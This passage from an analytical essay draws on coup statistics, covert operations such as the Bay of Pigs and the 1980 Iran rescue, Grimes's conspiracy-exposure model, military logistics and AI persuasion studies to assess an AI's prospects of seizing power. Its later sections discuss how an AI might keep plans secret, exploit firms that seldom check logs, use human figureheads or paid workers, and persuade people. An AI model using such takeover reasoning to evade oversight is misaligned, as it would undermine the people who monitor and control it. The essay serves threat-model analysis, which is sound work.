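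In Capozza's model, the winners purge the losers, so an officer who might prefer to wait and see rushes to join the likely winner. A reputation for savagery can therefore help a coup, but if people fear the plotters too much, joining them is no longer worth it. Only arms, command and closeness to the leader count in the model, so a large crowd adds nothing by itself.

Coups with broad support succeed more often. Baker and colleagues classed 82 attempts as strong because they had popular support, and 71 of these (87%) succeeded. Of the attempts they classed as neither strong nor weak, 55% succeeded. It is hard to know how much of this difference the support caused, because people are more willing to join a coup that already looks likely to win. None of the 198 weak attempts succeeded, but most of these appear to be plots that the authorities thwarted, which by definition could not have succeeded.

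### Why senior officers do better

The strongest statistical support for Singh's theory is that coups from higher ranks succeed more often. According to *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, Singh found that almost 70% of coups from the top of the military succeeded, against just over 40% from the middle ranks and under 30% from the bottom. Albrecht and colleagues found a similar gap when they divided plotters by political position instead of rank. Officers in the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it.

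Singh argues that generals' coups succeed more often because generals can more easily make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. They know the other commanders, they can shape the flow of information, and people believe them when they say the army supports them. But Sutton (2016), reviewing *Seizing Power*, points out that generals may simply have more force. One reply is that majors and colonels directly command the fighting units, yet their coups fail more often. Capozza likewise observes that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

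Generals' coups may succeed more often partly because generals are more careful about when they act. A defence minister with a comfortable life to lose may wait for excellent odds, while a captain with no prospects may settle for poor ones. Because of this selection effect, the gap in success rates between ranks could exaggerate the advantage of being a general.

Others think Singh underrates loyalty and belief. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that the 1967 plotters in Ghana controlled the messages going out, but lost when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. It also suggests that Singh may have cause and effect backwards, because if the government is popular, plotters may struggle to convince anyone that they are winning.

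Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that the database leaves out coups before 1950. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, they assured their colleagues that the entire army had joined them, but nobody believed them once it was clear that Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed to be leaning their way. The plotters had no chance once the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down.

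These cases are consistent with the idea that officers want to be on the winning side, but they also show that officers already have beliefs about which side could win, and that plotters can't change those beliefs at will. An announcement that everybody has accepted a new ruler works only if people can imagine everybody accepting that ruler.

### Moscow, Ankara and Seoul

In August 1991, a group of top Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev. They had the support of the senior military command and far more force than their opponents, who gathered around Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament building at the last moment. The coup collapsed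 soon afterwards. Powell and Thyne count it as a failure because the plotters deposed Gorbachev for only three days.

The plotters of the Turkish coup of July 2016 started from a much weaker position and failed. They were in a hurry, according to The Nation's *Why Turkey's Coup Failed*, because the government was about to issue arrest warrants for officers suspected of belonging to the Gülenist movement. In terms of the formula, they had little to lose by trying, so they accepted bad odds. They tried to persuade and then force the chief of staff, Hulusi Akar, to join them, but he refused. Henri Barkey, a Turkey specialist interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), said that there were too few soldiers on the streets, that many seemed not to know what they were supposed to do, and that the units did not appear to coordinate. They blocked only one side of a bridge across the Bosporus. That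 night, 249 people died.

The soldiers' confusion was not unusual. Defence in Depth's *How do Military Coups Fail?* (2016) says that troops in a coup often have no idea what they are doing or why, and that conscripts in particular may falter when ordered to shoot at a crowd. This is friction in Clausewitz's sense. To keep the plot secret, the plotters must leave most of their own soldiers uninformed, so the soldiers have to decide what to do during the coup itself.

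Orbach and Singh disagree about whether Turkey's failed coup counts against Singh's theory. Orbach thinks it does, because the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast to the nation, as plotters should under the theory. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan still addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, although Singh had argued that street protest rarely matters. Speaking on WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh called the coup a textbook failure, because plotters have to make a coup look inevitable and silence the stations they aren't using.

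Both readings fit the facts, which is a weakness of the theory, because any failed coup can be explained afterward by saying it didn't look inevitable enough. A proper test would measure what officers expected before they knew who had won, and interviews years later are a poor substitute.

Unlike the Turkish plotters, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, was the lawful commander of the armed forces. Late on 3 December 2024 he declared martial law, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. An officer who knew nothing of the plan delayed the helicopters carrying special forces by refusing to clear them to enter restricted airspace. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing over the fence, and about two and a half hours after the declaration all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him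 to drag the lawmakers out, but his troops never did. Yoon agreed to lift martial law about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Powell and Thyne's definition excludes this kind of event because the chief executive was the one grabbing power, and they removed 52 such self-coups from their candidates. The Cline Center's broader definition includes it. The case is useful for thinking about AI because Yoon had more formal authority than any plotter could hope for and still couldn't rely on people to carry out his orders. It also shows how quickly a society can react when its institutions work and its people are awake. If a plan needs surprised soldiers to cooperate for several hours, everyone else has that time to respond.

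### How much of this applies to an AI

The record may make an AI's prospects look too good, because all 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's list involved, by their definition, people inside the state. They excluded 153 events that were fighting by rebels or insurgents, 43 popular protests and 18 operations by foreign governments or mercenaries. Their 50% is thus the success rate of insiders. Even among military insiders, those outside the political elite succeeded only 29% of the time. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identified the leaders of 474 coups and found that senior officers were the largest group and that civilians led only a small number.

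An AI might begin with no troops, no rank and nobody accustomed to obeying it. If governments used it widely in ministries and military headquarters, it might gain some of the access an insider has. But a colonel who follows an AI's advice about fuel deliveries would not necessarily accept it as head of state. He would also doubt that the other colonels would accept it, and in a coordination game that doubt may be enough to make the coup fail. The AI could use a human figurehead, but then it would depend on that person's loyalty and nerve.

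The countries where coups succeed are also unusual. In the data used by Baker and colleagues, successful coups happened in countries that had gone less than six years, on average, since their last change of regime. In years without a coup, the average was about 17. Countries that had coups were also poorer. There is much less evidence about long-established, wealthy democracies, but it suggests that few people attempt coups there.

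In other ways, the record may understate an AI's chances. Coup-makers depend on allies, whose wavering ruined the attempts in Moscow, Ankara and Seoul. If machines could do the work of the soldiers whose consent a coup needs, the outcome would no longer depend on officers guessing which side will win. The contest would be more like a battle, which Singh says coups are not, and historical success rates would be a very poor guide to it.

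An AI that still needed people might be better than human plotters at persuading them. If outcomes depend on what officers believe about one another, a skilled persuader needs less force, as Yeltsin's side showed when it beat a stronger opponent. But Yeltsin was a well-known elected politician, and people could easily imagine him winning. The defenders would also be communicating, possibly with AI systems of their own, and in Turkey one phone call was enough to discredit the plotters' story.

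As long as an AI needs people's obedience to take over a state, its lack of standing probably matters more than any skill at persuasion. Its chances at an arbitrary moment would then be well below the 50% that human insiders achieve when they choose their moment. Success would still be possible, since the Cline Center lists 472 occasions on which a group took power. But those successes fall far short of a takeover that humans could no longer reverse. Powell and Thyne, for example, would count a coup as successful even if the junta fell on the eighth day.

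## What secrecy costs: covert operations

Governments also try to overthrow each other in secret, usually with far more money and staff than colonels plotting a coup. *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke, lists 64 covert and six overt American efforts to replace a foreign government during the Cold War, between 1947 and 1989. The covert methods included assassination plots, coups, election meddling and support for rebels. The covert efforts replaced the government in 25 cases (39%), while the overt ones succeeded about two thirds of the time. Most of the covert operations didn't stay secret, as Preble notes in *Covert Wars, To What End?* (2019), a review of the book.

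O'Rourke worked from archives, which record some operations that no newspaper reported at the time, so her list is probably less likely to miss quiet failures than the lists of coups are. But her figures don't show that secrecy by itself makes an operation less likely to succeed, because they include only six overt cases. Even if secrecy made no difference, the overt efforts would have at least four of the 29 successes by chance about 19% of the time.

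Covert and overt operations also differ in more than secrecy. A president who acts openly can send the army. A covert operation costs less and is easier to disown, so presidents may have approved more covert operations that were unlikely to succeed. But O'Rourke found that the easy covert successes tended to come against weak states, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, so the 39% success rate may be too high for harder targets. The rate also depends on what counts as success. Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde (2021) compare competing criteria for judging covert action. Replacing a government is only one possible test, and an operation can pass it even if the new ruler turns out to be useless to Washington.

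A state can often tolerate having its covert operations discovered. Preble's review also covers Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, which argues that rival powers frequently know about each other's hidden interventions and help hide them from the public, so that nobody feels forced to escalate. Even this looser secrecy hampers operations. Soviet pilots fighting secretly in the Korean War were ordered to use only a set of memorized Chinese words on the radio. Preble relays a veteran's recollection that this worked until the first real dogfight, when the pilots forgot the Chinese words and swore in Russian.

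### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,500 Cuban exiles whom the CIA had trained and armed landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated the failure, and his *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) describes a secret project that grew until nobody could plausibly hide it.

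In March 1960, President Eisenhower approved a small, slow plan. The CIA would train a few exiles to slip into Cuba and build up a guerrilla movement, while the CIA officers dealing with them posed as agents of American businessmen. The budget was $4.4 million, but one supplementary request brought in $28.2 million, and the final cost was about $46 million. The branch in charge grew from 40 people in January 1960 to 588 by the eve of the invasion, not counting the air staff.

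The project's cover began to fail early. By June 1960, American newspapers were hinting that its radio station was not an ordinary business. A Cuban defector said exiles in Miami all knew that the CIA was backing one of their leaders, and complained of "entirely too many Americans running around the area waving money." The project later advertised for donations to the station, which had a budget of $900,000 for the year, perhaps to make it look more genuine. The public sent in $330.

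As the force grew, the planners kept changing the plan to make an invasion look like a home-grown uprising. The troops would have to land quietly at night and capture ground with an airfield, so that the exiles' planes could operate from inside Cuba. The need for an airfield moved the landing from Trinidad, a town near mountains where the exiles could have fought on as guerrillas, to a strip of coast with a swamp behind it. Two days before the landing, the exiles' bombers attacked Castro's airfields, and one pilot flew to Florida and pretended to be a defector from Castro's air force. The White House called off the next strikes too late to stop the landing. Castro's remaining planes sank a supply ship, and the men on the beach ran out of ammunition.

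Kirkpatrick thought it too easy to blame the defeat on the cancelled strikes, as many people did. Castro's army might have crushed even a successful landing, and a better-run project might never have left the president with the decision about the strikes. In the survey, he mainly blamed the CIA's management. No senior officer ran the project full time, the air unit answered to a different chief, and the agency's own review committee never examined the plan. Few of the staff spoke Spanish. He also suggested that other parts of the CIA had sent their weakest people, because 17 of the 42 main operational officers ranked in the lowest third of their grade and nine in the lowest tenth. A random selection would include about 14 from the lowest third and about four from the lowest tenth, so only the second figure is unusual.

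*Lessons Unlearned* (Warner, 1998) reports that the survey infuriated the few senior officers allowed to read it. Richard Bissell, who had directed the operation as head of the clandestine service, had an aide write a formal reply that put much more of the blame on Washington's restrictions on air strikes. *CIA's Internal Investigation of the Bay of Pigs* (Pfeiffer, 2016) largely takes Bissell's side and accuses Kirkpatrick of setting out to blame Bissell, the CIA's director and the planners. Pfeiffer, a CIA staff historian, drafted this account before retiring in 1984. The agency's chief historian rejected the draft, and when the CIA released it in 2016, the agency warned readers about its poor scholarship and polemical tone.

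If Bissell was right, secrecy did a great deal of the damage, because Washington restricted the air strikes largely to hide America's part in them. Kirkpatrick attributed much of the trouble to ordinary bureaucracy, which could have ruined an open operation as well. But he also complained in his survey that the staff spent enormous effort on keeping the operation deniable, which he called a "chimera", and that the CIA was too small for what had become an open military campaign. There may have been no size at which the project was both small enough to hide and large enough to beat Castro's army.

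### Eight helicopters to Iran

The harm from secrecy was easier to measure in April 1980, when the United States tried to rescue the hostages in its embassy in Tehran. Eight helicopters left an aircraft carrier at night to fly nearly 600 nautical miles to a refuelling site in the desert, where they would pick up the rescue force. The next stage required six working helicopters. One crew abandoned their helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure, another turned back in a dust cloud, and a third arrived with a broken hydraulic pump. With five left, the commander called off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a refuelling plane, and eight men died.

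The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) presents a review of the failure by a panel of six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway. The panel thought a planner who could ignore secrecy would have wanted at least 10 helicopters, 11 under the most likely conditions, and up to 12 based on peacetime breakdown records. The carrier had room for a few more helicopters than it carried, and enough crews were available. The panel found no reason other than secrecy why 11 could not have taken off.

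The earlier formula for spare parts shows how much this might have mattered. Suppose each helicopter has a 75% chance of arriving fit to continue, and the breakdowns are independent. The chance of having at least six is then 68% with eight helicopters and 97% with eleven, so three extra helicopters cut the risk of falling short from about one in three to about one in 30.

But the breakdowns weren't independent, because all the helicopters flew into the same dust. Spares protect much less against a shared problem like this than against separate mechanical faults. Suppose that three nights out of four are clear and each helicopter is 85% reliable, while on the fourth night dust reduces this to 45%. The average is still 75%. Eight helicopters now give a 69% chance of having at least six, almost the same as before, but 11 give only 84%. On a dusty night, even 11 give just a 37% chance.

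Secrecy also made the dust more dangerous. The weather team had a table showing how often dust hung in the air along the route, but the pilots didn't know about it. To preserve secrecy, the planners had kept forecasters and pilots apart and passed information between them through an intelligence officer. They also decided against sending a plane ahead to check the weather, because another flight might attract attention.

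Then the crews kept radio silence. The leader landed, called the mission's commander on a special radio and was told to continue, but the other crews couldn't hear the conversation. The pilot who turned back was a few minutes from clear air. He said afterwards that he would have gone on if he had known the weather was good at the refuelling site, and his helicopter would have been the sixth. A short radio message could have prevented that failure. But the helicopters that did arrive were 50 to 85 minutes late, and the panel thought the delay might have wrecked the next stage anyway.

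Secrecy was also why nobody outside the planning team had tested the plan and the whole force had never rehearsed it together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff panel thought a few outside reviewers and a full rehearsal could have helped without revealing much, though it admitted that this was easy to say in hindsight. The planners' analysis of 18 months of breakdown data had suggested that eight helicopters were enough. The secret did hold until after the mission had failed, and nobody can say which extra person or flight would have exposed it.

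### How many people can keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out by now. In his model, the chance that at least one person has exposed a conspiracy after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

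Here N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose, and φ is the chance that at least one of them does so that year. Unless the group is enormous, φ is roughly p × N. The risk over t years then depends on N × t, the number of person-years of secret-keeping, so 100 people keeping a secret for ten years is about as risky as 1,000 people keeping it for one.

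Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. One was the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people for six years). Another was the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (6,700 people for 25 years). The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests (500 people for six years). PRISM gave the lowest p, about four in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a p 60 times as high.

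Grimes used the lowest figure, to be generous to conspirators. A five-year conspiracy could then have up to about 2,500 members, and a ten-year one about 1,250, while keeping the risk of exposure below 5%. The FBI figure would reduce the five-year limit to 42 people, so the limit is hard to rely on.

The paper also contained a mathematical mistake. For groups that shrink as members die, its graphs showed the probability that the secret had already come out rising and then falling, but that probability cannot fall. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, traced this to an elementary error in calculus, though he accepted that very large conspiracies are unlikely to last. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the integral of φ over time, so that the risk accumulates correctly as the group changes size. The results for groups of constant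 size, including the limits above, did not change.

The formula also has a problem with very large groups. It treats φ as a rate, but φ is a probability and can't exceed one, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies the model week by week, which gives 45 weeks for 886,640 drug company employees, compared with about three years for the yearly version. A sound model would give the same answer in weeks or years, but the difference is small for a few thousand people.

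The data are a more serious weakness. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three scandals were exposed. Nobody can count the conspiracies that weren't, so p may be too high. But Grimes also counted everyone in an institution as a conspirator, which lowers p. If only 100 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, p would have been about one in 800, and a group that wanted to keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years could have had only eight members. Hagen also relays the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed the three scandals had discovered them and weren't conspirators. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

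The record of coups suggests that plots against governments are exposed far faster than Grimes's model predicts. The authorities thwarted 281 of the 1,161 events on the Cline Center's list, or 24%, before the plotters could act. If a typical plot involved 50 people for six months, Grimes's highest p would give a risk of exposure of about 0.6%. To reach 24%, p would have to be more than 1% a year. The comparison is very rough because the size of the plots is a guess and the police uncovered some of them without help from a plotter. But police looking for a coup are very different from an unsuspecting public, and Grimes's model leaves out detection by outsiders.

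Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed before it is exposed, because secrecy often has to last only until the conspirators have what they want. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, adds that arguments like Grimes's can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members.

### The trade-off

Spare equipment, rehearsals and open communication all make a plan more likely to work if it stays secret, and all make it less likely to stay secret. The planner therefore has to consider the product of the two chances:

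P(success) = P(the secret holds) × P(the plan works, given that it holds)

The helicopters can show how this plays out. Keep the reliability at 75% each, with independent breakdowns, and suppose that every helicopter beyond the sixth adds some risk that the enemy notices the mission. The risks in this table are invented:

| Helicopters sent | Chance of at least six working | Overall chance if each extra one adds a 2% risk | With a 5% risk | With a 15% risk |
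|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 65% | 61% | 49% |
| 10 | 92% | 85% | 75% | 48% |
| 12 | 99% | 87% | 72% | 37% |

When watchers are unlikely to notice, the planner should send 12 helicopters. At a 5% risk of detection, the best number is ten, and the mission has a 75% chance of success, compared with 99% if nobody were watching. At a 15% risk, the planner's best chance is about even, and sending 12 helicopters lowers it to 37%. Better surveillance therefore weakens a secret plan even if it never catches anyone, because the plotters have to bring fewer spares.

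The trade-off between secrecy and reliability is worse for some operations than for others. A few trusted reviewers might have improved the Iran plan considerably with little risk of exposure, so a careful planner can sometimes gain reliability with almost no loss of secrecy. The Bay of Pigs planners had less room to adjust because their operation needed an army, which is hard to hide.

### Which of these costs would an AI pay?

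An AI could avoid some of the problems that exposed human conspiracies, such as a member confiding in a spouse or selling a book. If it could do most of the work itself, or with copies that do not defect, very few people might need to know, and Grimes's N could be close to zero. His model would then barely apply, except to any people the AI recruited. Those recruits might be quicker to talk than the employees of a spy agency, who have agreed to keep secrets and could go to prison for revealing them.

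An AI could try to avoid this by telling its human helpers nothing, but people who don't know what a job is for can't warn that it is about to go wrong. In the rescue mission, secrecy rules kept the forecasters, who knew about the dust, from telling the pilots, who needed to know. An AI might handle this better than the American planners did, since a single system could keep track of what every helper knew and work out who else needed to know it. But it would have to contact those helpers while the plan was under way, and the other side could find any of its messages.

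Detection by outsiders probably matters more for an AI than gossip does. Colonels can plot on a walk in the woods, but an AI works on other people's computers, and the owners can record what it does. Large activities also show up in electricity use, bills and deliveries, whoever is behind them. The Bay of Pigs project lost its cover partly because of the money and the Americans in Miami, and its ships would have been visible even if machines had replaced every exile who talked. How much this limits an AI depends on whether anyone reads the records. An AI could keep a secret much more easily at a company that gives its AI systems wide access and seldom checks the logs than at one that watches them closely.

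Rehearsal would be easier for an AI when the task is purely digital, because it could practise many times in private if it had a good copy of the system. But it couldn't privately rehearse how a general would react to an order or how thousands of officials would behave on the day, and those are the parts of a national takeover that most need practice.

Exposure would also do more harm to an AI than it usually does to a state. After the Bay of Pigs, President Kennedy accepted the resignations of Bissell and the CIA's director, but the United States remained a superpower and went on running covert operations. A company that caught its AI plotting could shut the system down or retrain it, and other companies would start checking their own AIs. An AI with so much to lose would probably give up more for secrecy. It would keep fewer spares, run fewer tests and communicate less, which would make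 its plan more likely to fail.

The need for secrecy hinders an AI much more when its goal is larger. Misusing some of a company's computers might involve no human accomplices and last a few days, so secrecy would add little friction beyond the company's own monitoring. Preparing to take over a state would involve far more people and activity, in a place where the police are already looking for plots. At that scale, the need for secrecy mostly lowers the chance of success, but it can also limit how much an AI can prepare before anyone notices. That limit would matter less if the AI could finish quickly once it was in the open, and more if the plan required a lot of equipment and labour.

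## Supplies, machines and human hands

Getting equipment and people to the right place on time is called logistics, and armies have the longest record of struggling with it.

### How supply limits armies

The best-known book on military supply is *Supplying War* (1977), historian Martin van Creveld's study of European campaigns from the seventeenth century to 1944. *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (Manning, 2021) summarizes its main argument that, until the late nineteenth century, an army mostly needed food for its soldiers and horses, which it could take or buy from the countryside as long as it kept moving. Armies carried their own ammunition, and in the war of 1870–71 Prussian infantrymen used an average of 56 rounds each, fewer than the army had brought.

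By 1914, armies needed a steady flow of shells, spare parts and new guns, which no village could provide. This tied them to their railways, and supply became harder the further they advanced. Trucks were more flexible, but they broke down and needed fuel of their own. In North Africa in 1941 and 1942, the German general Erwin Rommel had to supply any push into Egypt by truck along a single coast road, and he never had enough trucks to do it well.

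Another historian, John Lynn, thinks van Creveld made a good point but exaggerated how little supply changed between 1625 and 1914. Lynn also objects that the book leaves out naval warfare and the American experience. An essay on the book, *"Supplying War" – 40th Anniversary*, argues that both men overstate their case and that armies got supplies in whichever way took the least effort. This dispute is mainly about the age of horses, and it does little to weaken the claim that modern armies depend on a constant flow of supplies they can't find locally.

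Supply also takes people. McGrath (2007), in *The Other End of the Spear*, measured the share of combat troops in the US Army's major deployments since the First World War. They made up more than half of the force in 1918, but only 25% to 39% in the deployments since 1941. For each combat soldier, those later deployments had between one and a half and three other people in support, including headquarters staff. Martin, Barnett and McCarthy (2023), in *Russian Logistics and Sustainment Failures in the Ukraine Conflict*, repeat a newspaper's claim that the US Army deploys about ten support soldiers for every combat soldier, far above anything McGrath found.

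### The advance on Kyiv

In February 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine along several routes at once, hoping to reach Kyiv and topple the government before anyone could organize much resistance. A week later, a column of vehicles up to 40 miles long was stuck almost 20 miles from the city's outskirts. *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War* (Schwartz, Fink and colleagues, 2023) describes shortages of fuel, food and ammunition. Two tank regiments in the north-east abandoned more than 40 tanks for lack of fuel, and hungry soldiers reportedly looted shops.

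Martin and colleagues worked out how far Russian trucks could have supplied an invading army if everything had gone well. They took a formation of about 20,500 soldiers, which would need roughly 4,350 tons of supplies a day if it used its artillery heavily. The brigade supplying it can carry 1,870 tons at a time. Its trucks run for 12 hours a day and spend an hour loading and an hour unloading on each trip. If the front is d miles from the depot and the trucks average v miles an hour, then

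tons delivered per day = 1,870 × 12 / (2 + 2d/v)

At 45 miles an hour, the trucks can make three trips a day to a front 45 miles from the depots and deliver 5,610 tons, which is more than enough. If the front is 90 miles away, they can make two trips and deliver 3,740 tons, which is too little. The trucks can supply the army up to about 70 miles from the depots. The depots would have had to be some way behind the border for safety, so Martin and colleagues concluded that the army could have operated 40 to 60 miles inside Ukraine. If traffic halves the trucks' speed, the limit by the formula falls to about 35 miles from the depots.

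The estimate was close to what happened. Schwartz and colleagues quote a report that Russian troops east of Kyiv could get no further than 90 to 100 kilometres (about 60 miles) from their warehouses. Russia had also brought too few support troops. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 with a similar total force, just under 200,000, but with about 50 combat battalions to Russia's 100 or more, which left more troops for support. Secrecy made Russia's supply problems worse, as it had for the American helicopters in Iran. Most units received their orders only a day before the invasion, so they set off without enough fuel, food or maps.

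None of these analysts quantifies how much of the failure came from supply. Martin and colleagues say that supply failures doomed the initial invasion, but they trace the shortages largely to a plan that expected little resistance. Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022) blame unrealistic planning more than logistics. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists logistics alongside poor planning and low combat readiness. Much of the problem was bad planning rather than friction, because the plan would barely have worked even if nothing had gone wrong. But the plan also had too little slack to absorb ordinary traffic jams, let alone ambushes.

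The shortages didn't last. Russian forces in the south had captured railway lines and did better from the start. After Russia gave up on Kyiv and concentrated on the Donbas in the east, its supply lines became simpler and its artillery got enough shells. When Ukraine received rockets that could hit the depots, Russia moved them back, which slowed deliveries but kept the army fighting. Supply problems only delayed Russia's army, but the plan for Kyiv failed because it depended on speed.

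### What an AI consumes

The computers an AI runs on need electricity, cooling, network connections, repairs and eventually replacement. Power companies, chip factories, telecoms engineers and data-centre technicians provide these, and each of them has suppliers too.

Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model gives an idea of how much upkeep this involves. Meta used 16,384 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw more than 11 megawatts. The largest AI data centres now need close to a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. About 60% of all the interruptions involved the chips themselves, and at that rate roughly one chip in ten would have a fault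 each year.

Software handled almost all of these interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff. Many of the faulty chips may have worked again after a restart. A cluster that nobody repaired could therefore lose chips for years before it became useless, though a power cut would stop it much sooner. Chip faults would disrupt an AI that was only answering questions less than a training run, in which one fault can stop thousands of chips.

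In ordinary times, an AI can draw its supplies from the economy around it, much as the early armies van Creveld describes lived off the land. Electricity, computing time and repairs are all for sale, and somebody is usually already paying for them. An AI that misused a company's computers would add almost nothing to what those computers consume, so supply hardly limits local power. But an AI that wrecked the economy around it would have nowhere else to buy chips, whereas an army that had stripped one valley could march to the next. The AI would also depend on suppliers who could cut it off once they knew what it was doing.

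### Could an AI keep itself running?

An AI would escape this dependence if machines could do all the work that people now do to keep it going. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls this "self-sufficient AI" in a January 2026 essay of that name, meaning a population of AI systems and supporting machines that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build the robots that do all this. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

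The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between the two, Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their software or their bodies. Factories now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software, which could improve as quickly as other AI has. As early evidence, she points to Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, which is harder for a robot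 than dancing.

Lee also worries about repairs, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week gets little work done. In the long run, the number of working robots equals the number built each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts. If factories make 10,000 a year, there will eventually be 100,000 at work if each lasts ten years, but only about 190 if each lasts a week and nobody can repair it.

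Even good robots would take time to build. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take ten years to build ten million robots and between 13 and 14 to build 100 million. Cotra's forecast therefore requires faster production growth, a self-sufficient population that needs fairly few robots, or something other than robots to do the work. Lee's examples suggest that growth can be slow even after a machine works. Six years after he first saw Starship's delivery robots, the company was much bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will still need years to replace most ordinary ones.

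Another difficulty is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, because demand for chips already exceeds what the factories can make. She also expects future systems to be better at learning by trial and error. Her argument is plausible for chip factories, where profits are enormous, but it is less clear that it applies to the thousands of mundane businesses that supply them. Cotra hopes that general-purpose robots would cover those as well.

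Most takeovers also wouldn't require complete self-sufficiency. An AI would need it before killing everybody, since otherwise nobody would be left to maintain it. But Cotra thinks AI systems could control the world while still relying on people for important physical work. She guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to measure that number and track how it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. Lee doubts that it will fall so far soon. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people scattered around the world to do the rest, for example at a mine in Chile that supplies a material needed for chips.

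### Hiring and persuading people

Until robots are good enough to do the physical work, an AI could use people. The simplest method is to pay them, or to let their employer go on paying them. A technician replacing a broken power supply doesn't need to share the AI's goals. This works well for routine jobs that look harmless, but much less well once the job is obviously part of an attempt to seize power, because the technician may refuse, ask for far more money or call the police.

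Persuasion might help with that, and in some settings AI is now better at it than expert humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did.

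The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. The number of factual claims a persuader made predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. An AI might therefore lose some of its advantage in a spoken conversation, where nobody can listen to five times as many words in the same time, but the experiments didn't test this.

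In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional canvassers raised it by about seven. When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again after five to ten months.

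Those participants had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI that had to wait for a suitable moment to make its argument. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

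The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller one could easily have been chance. The main difficulty was getting basic income to come up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% still never saw a mention.

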